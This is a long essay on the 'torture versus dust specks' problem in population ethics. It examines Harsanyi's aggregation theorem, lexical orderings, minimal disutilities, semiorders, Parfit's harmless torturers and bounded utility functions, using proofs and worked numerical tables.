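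The general theorem has three assumptions, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out for a fixed, finite population. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies the expected utility axioms. So does the ranking of prospects as better or worse for each individual. The third assumption is the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how chance will turn out. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that we can choose a utility function $u_i$ for each person $i$ so that the overall value of a prospect $p$ is

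$$\sum_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. No single person's disutility has to be unlimited for this sum to become very large, because it can grow with the number of people.

The words "we can choose" allow unequal treatment. Each person's utilities have an arbitrary unit, and the three assumptions don't require Ann's speck to count as much as Bob's. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down a list of people, the specks would never add up to more than one full-weight speck. According to McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), Harsanyi dealt with this immediately after stating his theorem by adding comparisons between people and a requirement of impartiality. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) likewise gets a weighted sum first, from Pareto indifference,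 the part of the principle that the coin tosses used, and needs a further axiom to make the weights equal.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had added up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which might not measure well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to one precise numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise in this way. The dispute affects whether Harsanyi defended utilitarianism, but it matters less for the specks because the theorem gives the overall ranking of outcomes whatever we call the numbers.

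A shorter argument from the same assumptions applies directly to the case. Suppose we can either give each of $N$ people a speck, or draw lots and torture one of them. If $N$ is large enough, each person would be better off with a $1/N$ chance of torture than with a certain speck. The lottery is then better overall, by the Pareto principle. If it also makes no difference who the victim is, torturing a particular person is no worse than the lottery, and so is better than the specks. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* credits a version of this argument to Elliott Thornley. It also reports a dissent from Ibrahim Dagher, who thinks the disutility of similar pains approaches a limit. Dagher says he would rather suffer a slightly worse speck for certain than an ordinary speck with a minuscule chance of torture. If he would prefer this however small the chance, he rejects continuity. He still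 gives the additive view a probability of about 0.4.

An early respondent to Yudkowsky objected instead that thinking about each person's tiny risk hides that someone will certainly suffer the torture. This is an objection to the ex ante Pareto principle. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject that principle. In the first coin toss, one person always ends up worse off than the other, and in the second they always end up equal. Someone who prefers the second toss for that reason thinks two specks are less than twice as bad as one. Several early respondents said it was better to spread misery evenly.

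Other critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, question whether the overall ranking should satisfy the expected utility axioms. If a speck is equally bad for Ann and Bob, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets it is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, though many people would call the toss fairer. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* adds that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different subjective probabilities, which isn't a problem for coins and fair lotteries. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) doesn't assume expected utility for either society or individuals. It derives an additive rule from two weak dominance principles, one about risky states and one about individuals, and covers choices that affect who will exist.

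McCarthy and colleagues drop continuity and completeness but keep independence and a set of Pareto conditions. Utilities then take values in a partially ordered vector space, where some pairs of values may have no ranking. The overall ranking still comes from a sum of individual utilities if the population is finite. For an infinite population, a linear map replaces the sum, but we can still divide the population into two groups and add their contributions.

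But a sum of this kind need not support Yudkowsky's conclusion. Suppose each person's utility is a pair of numbers, the first for torture and the second for specks, and we compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. Then $N$ specks total $(0, -N)$ and one torture is $(-1, 0)$. Every speck adds the same amount, but the torture is worse for every $N$. So harms can add equally across people without continuity, but the conclusion that enough specks are worse than the torture depends on the real-number scale in the third premise.

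### When each speck adds less than the last

The specks can outweigh the torture even if the increments aren't equal. If every speck adds at least a fixed amount $d > 0$, the specks outweigh the torture once there are more than $T/d$ people. Increments that shrink towards zero can also be enough, because their sum can still grow without limit. In the table, the torture is assumed to be 10^16 times as bad as the first speck.

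| Disutility added by the $n$th speck | Total for $N$ specks | Specks needed to outweigh the torture |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | $Ne$ | just over $10^{16}$ |
| $e/\sqrt{n}$ | about $2e\sqrt{N}$ | about $2.5 \times 10^{31}$ |
| $e/n$ | about $e \ln N$ | about $10^{4.3 \times 10^{15}}$ |
| $e/n^2$ | always below $1.65e$ | no number is enough |

The number in the third row is smaller than a tower of five threes, while 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. This is why Yudkowsky told his early critics that their way of adding harms would have to be "effectively flat" to make a difference. One of them replied with the weights in the last row, which list the harms from worst to least bad and divide the $n$th by $n^2$. With these weights, the total for any number of specks is less than twice the badness of one speck.

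So the second premise can be weaker. It only needs to say that the increments don't shrink so fast that their sum stays below $T$. A limit on the sum blocks the argument only if the limit is no higher than $T$. Someone who adopts such a limit still has to explain why Ann's speck should matter less because a stranger gets one too.

### Air molecules and specks

The air-molecule example, in which no single molecule matters but enough pressure kills, seems to be a counterexample to adding small harms. At normal pressure, roughly 3 × 10^23 molecules strike each square centimetre of the eye every second, but the harm isn't proportional to their number. A diver ten metres down experiences about twice the normal pressure and can be comfortable, while a person in a vacuum, with no molecules hitting the eye, soon dies.

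The molecules all act on one body, so we have to look at the person's whole condition to work out how bad a given pressure is. Neither separability nor Harsanyi's theorem lets us divide that condition into contributions from single molecules, because both are about how well off people are, and a molecule can't be better or worse off.

Let $f(k)$ be the disutility for one person of having $k$ specks in the eye. Additivity across people says that if Ann has $k_1$ specks, Bob has $k_2$, and so on, the total is

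$$f(k_1) + f(k_2) + \dots$$

Adding harms across people puts no restriction on the shape of $f$. An early commenter compared ten specks a second for an hour in one person's eye with a single speck for each of 36,000 people, and thought the first was probably worse. An additive view is consistent with this judgment, because $f(36{,}000)$ may be much greater than $36{,}000 \times f(1)$. If we sent each extra molecule to a different person, nobody would notice anything, and the total harm would be zero. Each speck, however, is already a small harm by itself.

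Yudkowsky also argued that if any harm adds up to less than the sum of its parts, it should be the fifty years of torture, because the victim has time to get used to it, whereas each speck happens to a different person.

People who argue for choosing torture can also confuse the two kinds of adding. Some commenters imagined facing the same choice 10^17 times over fifty years. Always choosing the specks would put more than sixty million specks a second into every eye and blind all 3^^^3 people. That is a good reason not to choose specks every time, but the damage comes from specks building up in the same eyes, so the example doesn't show how bad one speck each would be.

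Harms to different people can also interact. A commenter imagined aliens who kill half of humanity four times, each time waiting for the population to recover to 300 million, for a total of 600 million deaths. Killing all 300 million at once would cause half as many deaths but seems much worse, because humanity would have no future. Yudkowsky's principle allows for this, since it covers only harms to different people that do not interact.

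### Nobody suffers the total

A reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog objected that suffering exists only within a conscious subject, so a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion separate events that "never 'meet' to form a collective mountain of pain." The torture victim experiences all of the agony, but nobody experiences more than one speck. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

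The objection is right about the experiences, but the additive argument doesn't require anyone to feel $Ne$, which is a number used to rank outcomes. It is worse for two people to suffer fifty years of torture each than for one person to do so, although nobody feels both tortures. Harsanyi's argument also treats people separately, since it depends only on what is better or worse for each person and doesn't combine their experiences. A similar reply applies to readers who said that suffering doesn't obey arithmetic. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* points out that some arguments for the same verdict require only judgments about which of two outcomes is worse, with no units of pain.

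Refusing ever to add harms across people has a serious drawback. Leximin, for example, avoids adding. It ranks outcomes by how badly off the worst-off person is, and compares the next worst-off only to break ties. *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster* describes a case in which A faces a million years of torture and B faces 999,999 years. Leximin favours sparing A one second over sparing B all 999,999 years.

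Rejecting leximin doesn't commit us to adding every harm to every other, so the example doesn't settle the case of the specks. Someone could count one torture against another, and one speck against another, but never specks against a torture. That person can accept the second premise, which only adds specks to specks, but rejects the third, which puts specks and torture on a common scale. They would then have to say where the scale breaks along a chain of harms from the torture to the speck, each slightly milder than the last.

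## A smallest possible disutility

The argument for choosing torture works whether or not there is a smallest harm. But the commenter who suggested 1 over Graham's number made a more general claim: if some action has a minimal disutility, utilities are so unlike the real numbers that we can't multiply them in the usual sense. Whether this follows depends on what is supposed to be minimal. Taking the status quo as the baseline, with utility 0, there could be:

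- a least bad outcome, meaning one that is worse than the status quo but no worse than any other bad outcome
- a least bad prospect, meaning the same thing for prospects, including those that involve chance
- a least increment, meaning a smallest positive amount by which one more harm can make things worse

### Halving

The commenter was right that the real numbers have no smallest positive element. No ordered vector space has one, because half of any positive element is also positive, and smaller. To prove this, let $v$ be any element greater than 0. The order respects multiplication by positive numbers, so $\tfrac12 v > 0$. Adding $\tfrac12 v$ to both sides gives

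$$v = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 v > \tfrac12 v.$$

So $\tfrac12 v$ lies strictly between 0 and $v$, and $v$ can't be the smallest.

The proof for an ordered field is similar. The number 2 is positive, so 1/2 must be positive too, since otherwise 2 × 1/2 couldn't equal 1. Half of any positive $x$ is therefore positive, and it is smaller than $x$ because adding it to itself gives $x$. So an ordered field has no smallest positive element, even if it contains infinitesimals.

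The proof doesn't apply to the whole numbers, because 1/2 isn't one of them. The smallest positive whole number is 1, and we can still multiply any whole number by any count. So if there is a smallest harm, utilities can't form a field or a vector space, but they can still form an ordered group, which is all that multiplying by a count requires.

If there is a smallest harm, every amount of badness is almost inevitably a whole-number multiple of the smallest. Suppose we can add, subtract and compare amounts of badness, that $e$ is the smallest positive amount, and that enough copies of $e$ exceed any given amount. Take any positive amount $x$, and let $n$ be the largest whole number for which $ne$ is no greater than $x$. The remainder $x - ne$ is at least 0 and less than $e$. Since $e$ is the smallest positive amount, the remainder is 0 and $x = ne$. If $x$ is the badness of fifty years of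 torture, the torture is exactly as bad as $n$ smallest harms, and $n + 1$ of them are worse.

Without the assumption about enough copies, a smallest harm can coexist with a torture that no number of specks can match. If the earlier pairs, which are compared on torture first and specks second, contain only whole numbers, the smallest harm is (0, 1), one speck, and no number of copies of it reaches (1, 0), one torture. Copies of a speck also never reach one torture when the pairs contain real numbers, although there is then no smallest harm. The order of comparison prevents the specks from outweighing the torture, whether or not a smallest harm exists.

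### Outcomes, prospects and increments

Expected utility theory can handle a least bad outcome. Suppose the speck is the least bad outcome, with utility −1, and the status quo has utility 0. A 50% chance of a speck, with the status quo otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5. The gamble can have this expected utility even though no outcome has a utility of −0.5, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5 even though no face has 3.5 spots. Whenever there are finitely many outcomes and at least one is bad, some bad outcome must be no worse than the other bad ones, so the theory would be of little use if it couldn't handle this case.

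A least bad prospect, however, contradicts the independence axiom. Let $s$ be the status quo for certain, and let $d$ be any prospect worse than $s$, such as a certain speck. Let $m$ be a fair coin toss that gives $s$ on heads and $d$ on tails.

The status quo $s$ and the coin toss $m$ both give $s$ on heads, so by independence only tails matters. On tails $m$ gives $d$, which is worse than $s$, so $m$ is worse than $s$ and is therefore bad. But $m$ is less bad than $d$, because both give $d$ on tails, and on heads $m$ gives $s$, which is better than $d$. Since $d$ could be any bad prospect, no bad prospect is the least bad.

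This proof uses neither numbers nor the continuity axiom, so even someone who thinks torture is infinitely worse than a speck can't believe in a least bad prospect if they accept independence.

Someone who gives up independence to keep a least bad prospect will have trouble with small changes in risk. Suppose every prospect must have a whole-number disutility, with 0 for the status quo and 1 for a certain speck. As the chance of a speck rises from 0% to 100%, the disutility has to jump from 0 to 1 somewhere. If it jumps at 30%, raising the chance from 29% to 31% is as bad as a whole speck, and raising it from 31% to 100% isn't bad at all. (Rounding the lower chances down to zero is one way of ignoring small probabilities.)

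A least increment causes no problem when the harms are certain to happen. It even helps the case for torture, because if every extra speck adds at least that much, enough specks outweigh any finite harm. A least increment therefore rules out an upper limit on the total, but a least bad outcome does not. For example, if $n$ specks have a disutility of $1 - 1/2^n$, the total stays below 1 and a single speck is the least bad outcome.

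So the commenter's conclusion is correct for multiplication by a probability, if the minimum is a least bad prospect. But Yudkowsky described a speck that certainly happens and multiplied its disutility by a number of people, which a minimum doesn't prevent.

A least bad prospect would still undermine one reason for multiplying by the number of people. Harsanyi's argument for this compares coin tosses by multiplying the disutility of each result by 1/2. Someone who believes in a least bad prospect can keep adding specks across people, but would need a different justification, such as separability.

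### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

Our senses can't register arbitrarily small differences, which is one reason to believe in a smallest harm. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, proposed to measure pleasure in "just perceivable" increments, which he insisted were finite, not infinitesimal. The intensity of a pleasure is then a whole number, the count of increments between zero and that pleasure.

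To find the total, Edgeworth multiplied this intensity by the duration of the pleasure and by the number of people who have it. He wrote that a census can count people and clocks can measure time, and that the difficulty lies in the intensity. He asked only that, as a practical rule, we want a pleasure six steps above zero for 100 people as much as a pleasure two steps above zero for 300 people, if they last equally long. This rule multiplies a whole-number utility by a count of people, but he didn't insist that the six-step pleasure is literally three times as great as the two-step one.

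The rule assumes that all just perceivable steps are equal, which Edgeworth called "a first principle incapable of proof". He compared it to the practice in probability theory of treating cases as equally likely when we see no material difference between them. He also argued informally that if one step were more pleasant than another, it would consist of at least two just perceivable steps, and so it wouldn't be just perceivable.

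This argument works only if we can perceive every difference in pleasantness. If some differences are too slight to perceive, one step might be a third larger than another without containing two steps. Edgeworth admitted that his reasoning had "no pretence to deduction" and that physicists don't measure this way. The same rise in temperature may feel larger at one time than at another, but a physicist would still call the two rises equal. Edgeworth thought, with some hesitation, that we should measure differences in pleasure by how large they feel.

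Edgeworth's own comparisons suggest that the unit is not a true minimum. He likened the just perceivable increment to a force just strong enough to turn a balance against friction. A weaker force is still greater than zero even though it doesn't turn the balance, and two such forces together may turn it. He also described atoms of pleasure as "more continuous than sand, more discrete than liquid", with a region of half-conscious feeling around each one.

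His totals are not always whole numbers either. He described people whose concern for others lies between pure selfishness and pure utilitarianism. Such a person gives a neighbour's pleasure a fraction of the weight of their own, and the fraction shrinks as social distance grows. If the fraction is one half, one just perceivable pleasure for the neighbour adds 0.5 to the total.

### Luce's cups of coffee

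If unnoticeable differences in utility were differences of zero, indifference would be transitive, so a person indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, would also be indifferent between A and C. The usual theory of utility assumes this, which requires people to tell apart any two levels of utility, however close. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, the psychologist Duncan Luce (1956) studied preferences for which transitivity of indifference fails.

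Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats Luce's best-known example. A man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five. He is indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

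Suppose he notices a difference between two cups only when they are more than 60 places apart. He is indifferent between cups 0 and 60, and between cups 60 and 120, but he prefers cup 0 to cup 120, so "no noticeable difference" isn't transitive. He never notices a single step, but he always notices a hundred steps, which add a whole cube.

Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. Suzuki gives a definition from the logician Dana Scott and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, which has three conditions:

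1. Nobody prefers a thing to itself.
2. If someone prefers $w$ to $x$ and $y$ to $z$, they also prefer $w$ to $z$ or $y$ to $x$.
3. If someone prefers $w$ to $x$ and $x$ to $y$, then for any fourth thing $z$ they prefer $w$ to $z$ or $z$ to $y$.

Scott and Suppes proved that, for finitely many alternatives and any positive threshold $\delta$, a preference is a semiorder exactly when we can assign numbers so that

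$$x \text{ is preferred to } y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

The third condition is easy to see with numbers. If $w$ is more than $\delta$ above $x$, and $x$ is more than $\delta$ above $y$, then $w$ is more than $2\delta$ above $y$, so nothing can be within $\delta$ of both $w$ and $y$.

For the coffee, we can give cup $i$ the utility $-i$ and set the threshold $\delta$ at 60. The man can't tell cups 0 and 1 apart, but their utilities differ by 1. We can see the difference from his other choices, because he prefers cup 0 to cup 61 but is indifferent between cup 1 and cup 61. Utilities can therefore differ by less than the threshold for noticing a difference.

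These numbers aren't von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They come from choices between cups, with no risk involved, and the man's choices violate the transitivity axiom. He finds cup 120 at least as good as cup 60, and cup 60 at least as good as cup 0, but he doesn't find cup 120 at least as good as cup 0.

If we treat his indifference as equality, then in Aryal's ledger group cup 0 equals cup 1, cup 1 equals cup 2, and so on up to cup 400. Every utility function that comes from the group must then give all 401 cups the same value, although the man prefers the first to the last.

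### Ng's finite sensibility

In *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng based an argument for utilitarianism on the limits of perception, which he calls finite sensibility. He later gave a simple version in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Its main axiom says that, in a population with an even number of people, if at least half prefer one alternative and nobody prefers the other, then the first is better for society. The remaining people may be slightly worse off under the first alternative, but not by enough to make them prefer the second.

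Ng then infers that social welfare stays the same if half the population becomes better off and the other half worse off, each by an amount just too small to perceive. This inference assumes that social welfare changes continuously with people's utilities. Suppose four people all start with a utility of 10, where one unit is the largest change in utility that a person can't perceive.

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Dev |
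|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the first change | 11 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| After the second change | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In each change, two people gain an imperceptible unit and two lose one, so social welfare stays the same. By the end, Bob and Cara are back where they started, Ann has gained two units and Dev has lost two. Ann's gain must therefore exactly make up for Dev's loss. The same reasoning works for any pair of people and any starting point, and Ng concludes that social welfare is the unweighted sum of everyone's utilities.

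The argument depends on imperceptible changes having nonzero utility. Nobody perceives either change alone, but Ann would perceive the two together. If each had a utility of zero, the two together would too. Ng's unit is therefore a convenient measure, but a life can get better or worse by a smaller amount.

His axiom also comes close to assuming the equality that Edgeworth couldn't prove. Suppose Dev could lose a good deal of well-being without perceiving it, while Ann perceives the slightest gain. The axiom allows perceptible gains for half the population to outweigh any imperceptible losses for the rest. Someone who thinks Dev's loss might be larger than Ann's gain has a reason to reject the axiom.

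Using perception as a common unit has a related problem. If Ann can tell apart ten levels of pain between no headache and a severe one, and Bob can tell apart only five, then Ann's severe headache counts for twice as much as Bob's. It may hurt her twice as much, or she may just be better at telling pains apart.

### Harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that tests whether an unnoticeable harm has any disutility. Each of a thousand torturers has one victim, who is already in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can notice, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can say that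 he made nobody noticeably worse off.

The excuse has some merit. If a pain is only as bad as it feels, and a turn of the switch makes no difference the victim can feel, it is hard to see how the turn could make the pain worse. An axiom in Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, supports the excuse when there is only one victim. Ng, comparing their theory with his own, explains that a change in only one person's situation doesn't matter to society if that person can't tell the difference.

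But the turns can't all have zero disutility if each setting of the machine has a definite one. Let $D_k$ be the disutility of setting $k$, with the initial mild pain as the baseline, so that $D_0 = 0$. Then

$$D_{1000} = (D_1 - D_0) + (D_2 - D_1) + \dots + (D_{1000} - D_{999}).$$

If every bracket were zero, the severe pain would be no worse than the mild pain. So at least one turn must add a thousandth of the total or more, even though the victim can't notice it.

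One could reply that most turns add nothing and a few add a lot. Suppose ten of the thousand turns each add a tenth of the total, and the torturers don't know which ten. A turn then has a 1% chance of adding a tenth, so its expected disutility is a thousandth of the total, the same as if every turn were equally bad. Each torturer turns a thousand switches, so his expected contribution equals one victim's severe pain, just as under the old method. The reply also requires the victim's pain to get much worse at ten points without the victim noticing, which is harder to believe than a thousand slight changes.

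Argenziano and Gilboa avoid the contradiction by letting society's indifference be non-transitive, like the coffee drinker's. On Ng's account of their theory, society adds up people's utilities, measured in just noticeable differences, and has a preference only when the totals differ by at least one unit. Suppose a hundred turns make one noticeable difference, and each turn contributes equally. Turning one switch once causes a loss of 0.01, which is too small by itself to give society a preference. Pressing the button causes a loss of 0.01 to each of a thousand victims, or 10 in total, so society objects even though no individual victim would.

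The same issue comes up with money. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine taking one cent from each member of a large population, none of whom notices, and making one person rich. Ng replies that his axiom doesn't imply that this scheme is an improvement, because it requires at least half the people to be noticeably better off and here only one is. But he accepts that transferring a cent between two people is an improvement if only the recipient notices the difference and the transfer has no other bad effects. He adds that Argenziano and Gilboa's sum has the same implication, since the giver's unnoticed loss is smaller than the recipient's gain.

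Parfit thought that a pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. On his view, how bad a pain is depends on how much the victim minds it or wants it to stop, and that can change slightly without the victim being able to tell. This seems right, because noticing a change requires remembering the earlier pain as well as feeling the present one. Parfit added that people who disagree should still condemn the torturers, because the torturers know that together they inflict severe pain.

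If Parfit is right, a speck too faint to notice could still be slightly bad. Yudkowsky's speck is noticeable anyway, since it irritates the eye until a blink clears it, so the limits of perception are no reason to count its harm as zero.

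## Utility functions with a limit

If the total disutility of specks has an upper limit, and the disutility of fifty years of torture exceeds that limit, then no number of specks outweighs the torture.

### Kinds of limit

A utility function can limit how good outcomes can be, how bad they can be, or both. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the classic statement of the view that extra years of happy life have bounded value. They doubt this view, and they doubt a limit on badness even more, because additional years of bad life don't seem to get less bad.

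A limit on utility has no definite size until we choose a unit, so Beckstead and Thomas define limits by ratios. Harms have a limit if there is some harm $x$ and some number $n$ such that no finite harm is more than $n$ times as bad as $x$, measured from a chosen baseline.

Outcomes may reach the limit or only approach it. Suppose each speck lowers utility by 0.001 until the total loss reaches 1, and specks after that make no difference. The thousandth speck reaches the limit, and a chooser with this utility function wouldn't pay a penny to spare a billion more people a speck each. If the total loss only approaches 1, every further speck makes things worse, so she always prefers fewer specks, though she may care very little about the last billion.

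### Why the increments must shrink

Suppose every further harm adds at least $d$ to the total disutility, where $d$ is greater than zero. Then $N$ harms cost at least $Nd$. If the total can't exceed $B$, then $Nd \le B$, and so

$$N \le \frac{B}{d}.$$

If the total is limited to 1 and each harm adds at least 0.001, there can be at most 1,000 harms. A limit, a minimum increment and an unlimited supply of harms therefore cannot all be combined, although any two of them can.

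The commenter who proposed 1 over Graham's number also held that the world can't contain anything like that many people, so he in effect gave up the unlimited supply. If both claims are right, each additional speck is as bad as the first, but the total stays below one torture because the population is limited.

If the total harm has a limit $B$ and the supply of harms is unlimited, there can be no minimum amount that every harm adds. For every positive $d$, at most $B/d$ harms can add $d$ or more, so the increments shrink towards zero. Shrinking increments don't guarantee a limit, however, since the increments $e/n$ discussed earlier shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit. A utility function with a limit can still have a least bad outcome.

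### A worked example

Let one speck cost $e$, and let each further speck use up the same fraction, $e/B$, of the distance that remains to the limit $B$. After $N$ specks, a fraction $(1-e/B)^N$ of the distance is left, and the total disutility is

$$D(N) = B\left(1-\left(1-\frac{e}{B}\right)^N\right).$$

When $B$ is 1 and $e$ is 0.5, the specks have totals of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. The table uses a limit of 1 and a first speck of 0.001.

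| Specks | Total disutility | Ordinary multiplication | Added by the next speck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000999 |
| 10 | 0.00996 | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| 100 | 0.0952 | 0.1 | 0.000905 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.000368 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.000000045 |

Ordinary multiplication is wrong by less than half a per cent for ten specks, but it gives ten times the right answer for 10,000. The error becomes serious when the number of specks approaches $B/e$, which is 1,000 here.

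The ratio $B/e$ also determines which risks this chooser will accept. One certain speck lowers her utility by 0.001. A one-in-a-thousand chance of any number of specks lowers her expected utility by less than that, because no number of specks lowers utility by as much as 1. She therefore prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of 3^^^3 specks to a single certain speck. Raising the limit makes the chance she would accept smaller, but however high the limit, she would still accept some chance of 3^^^3 specks to avoid one certain speck.

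### Combining two groups

Suppose one group of people has specks with a total disutility of $x$, and a separate group has specks with a total of $y$. The first group leaves a fraction $1-x/B$ of the distance to the limit, and the second leaves a fraction $1-y/B$ of what remains. The combined disutility is

$$B\left(1-\left(1-\frac{x}{B}\right)\left(1-\frac{y}{B}\right)\right) = x+y-\frac{xy}{B}.$$

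With our numbers, 500 specks reduce utility by about 0.3936. Two such groups reduce it by 0.3936 + 0.3936 − 0.1549, or 0.6323, which matches the table's figure for 1,000 specks. When $B$ is 1, the formula is the same as that for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, which also can't exceed 1.

The term $xy/B$ multiplies one disutility by another, which is usually meaningless but is meaningful here because the baseline fixes the zero and the limit sets the unit. If we double every disutility, $xy$ becomes four times as large and $B$ twice as large, so the term also doubles.

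A logarithm turns the rule back into ordinary addition. Define

$$L(x) = -B\ln\left(1-\frac{x}{B}\right).$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the combined disutility of the two groups has the value $L(x)+L(y)$ on the new scale. One speck has the value 0.0010005 on this scale, 1,000 specks have 1.0005, and 10,000 have 10.005. Equal harms again add equal amounts, and the total has no limit.

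Both scales put outcomes in the same order, but only the bounded one ranks risks correctly. On the logarithmic scale, a 50% chance of 2,000 specks has the same average value as 1,000 specks for certain. On the bounded scale, 2,000 specks have a disutility of 0.865, so the gamble has an expected disutility of 0.432, and the chooser prefers it to 1,000 certain specks, which have a disutility of 0.632. She can multiply by the number of specks on the logarithmic scale and by probabilities on the bounded scale, but no single scale allows both.

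### Velocities and other bounded quantities

Physics has a well-known quantity of this kind. If a spaceship travels at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to itself, the probe moves at 0.8 of the speed of light relative to the starting point. In special relativity, velocities $v$ and $w$ in the same direction combine to give

$$\frac{v+w}{1+vw/c^2},$$

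where $c$ is the speed of light. The formula differs from the one for specks, but here too another scale restores addition. Physicists call it rapidity, and it is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of $v/c$. Half the speed of light has a rapidity of 0.549, and 0.8 of the speed of light has exactly twice that. Narens and Luce (1976) found a qualitative assumption, one about comparisons and not about numbers, that is equivalent to the relativistic law.

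Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, explain when a quantity has an additive scale. They start with objects that we can compare and combine, such as rods laid end to end. The order and grouping of the rods must not affect the total length. Adding the same rod to each of two others must not change how they compare, and two copies of a rod must be longer than one. Enough copies of any rod must be at least as long as any other rod. Whenever one rod is longer than another, there must also be a third rod so short that the shorter rod and the third together are still shorter than the longer one.

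Groups of specks in different eyes satisfy every condition except the last. Eleven specks are worse than ten, and nothing smaller than a speck is available to fit between them. Luce and Suppes report that a different version of the condition about enough copies makes the last one unnecessary. Specks therefore have an additive scale, their number, even for our chooser with the bounded utility function. We can tell that her utilities have a limit only from her choices between risks, not from her ranking of outcomes.

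An outcome that reached the limit would break these conditions. Adding specks to it would change nothing, just as adding a slower velocity to the speed of light gives the speed of light again, and no number of copies of a lesser harm would equal it. *Foundations of Measurement*, a 1971 treatise by Luce, Suppes, David Krantz and Amos Tversky, separately covers quantities that have such a maximum.

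Probability has a limit of 1 for a different reason. Probabilities add in the ordinary way, but only for events that can't happen together. The six faces of a fair die have probabilities of 1/6 each, which add up to 1, and there is no seventh face to add. Luce and Suppes treat this as addition that is only sometimes possible. The commenter's world has the same sort of limit, because it runs out of people before the specks outweigh the torture, whereas shrinking increments produce a limit like the speed of light. Luce and Narens (1981) warned that bounded variables in general, including loudness and brightness, raised tricky problems that nobody yet fully understood.

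### Risks of specks and risks of torture

Bounded utilities can still be multiplied by probabilities, because averages of numbers between 0 and $B$ stay in that range. A 50% chance of 1,000 specks has an expected disutility of half of 0.632, or 0.316, which makes it as bad as about 380 specks for certain.

Suppose there is also a torture with a disutility of 10, which is added to the disutility of any specks. The disutility of the specks alone is always less than 1, so she chooses 3^^^3 specks over the torture, as many of Yudkowsky's critics do.

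She still treats the torture as only finitely bad. A 5% chance of it has an expected disutility of 0.5, and 693 specks have slightly more than that, so she would accept the 5% chance to avoid them. A 9% chance has an expected disutility of 0.9, which takes 2,302 specks to exceed. At 10% the expected disutility is 1, and no number of specks is as bad. The threshold is the limit on the specks' disutility divided by the disutility of the torture. A chooser who found it too high could assign the torture a billion times more disutility, but there would still be some chance of torture that she would accept to prevent enough specks. This doesn't seem to be a defect in itself, since people routinely accept tiny risks of terrible injury to avoid small inconveniences.

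Risks to many people cause more trouble. Suppose 1,000 people face one of two prospects. In one, we toss a coin, and everyone gets a speck if it lands heads. In the other, we draw lots and give specks to exactly 490 of them. Each person has a 50% chance of a speck under the coin toss and a 49% chance under the draw, so the draw is better for everyone. But the expected disutility is 0.316 for the coin toss and 0.388 for the draw, so the chooser prefers the coin toss.

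All 1,000 people would rather she chose the draw, even if she points out that the coin toss offers a chance that nobody suffers. Her preference for the coin toss therefore violates Harsanyi's ex ante Pareto principle. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows more generally that bounded utilities, combined with an additive ranking of outcomes, sometimes favour a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

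### Dependence on distant people

Under the example function, the value of helping someone depends on how many other people are suffering. Sparing Ann a speck is worth 0.001 if nobody else has one, but if 10,000 strangers in another galaxy have specks, sparing her is worth only 0.000000045. The chooser would accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of torture to spare Ann in the first case, but only about a 1 in 220 million chance in the second, even though Ann's speck hurts just as much.

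This is the Egyptology objection again. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* traces it to the philosopher Jeff McMahan and to Parfit. Beckstead and Thomas use it against limits on value, arguing that if value has a limit, events in remote regions of space and time can dramatically affect which actions are best.

We can avoid the dependence by putting all harms, including the torture, under a single limit, as in the earlier example with a disutility of $1-1/2^S$. With our numbers, a total harm of $S$ has a disutility of $1-0.999^S$. Distant harms now shrink the difference in disutility between any two outcomes by the same factor. That amounts to a change of unit, so they don't affect any choice, even a risky one.

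But enough specks then outweigh the torture, as before. The function also has no limit on the good side. If we count benefits as negative harms, 10,000 units of benefit have a utility of about 22,000, and each further 10,000 units multiply that utility by about 22,000.

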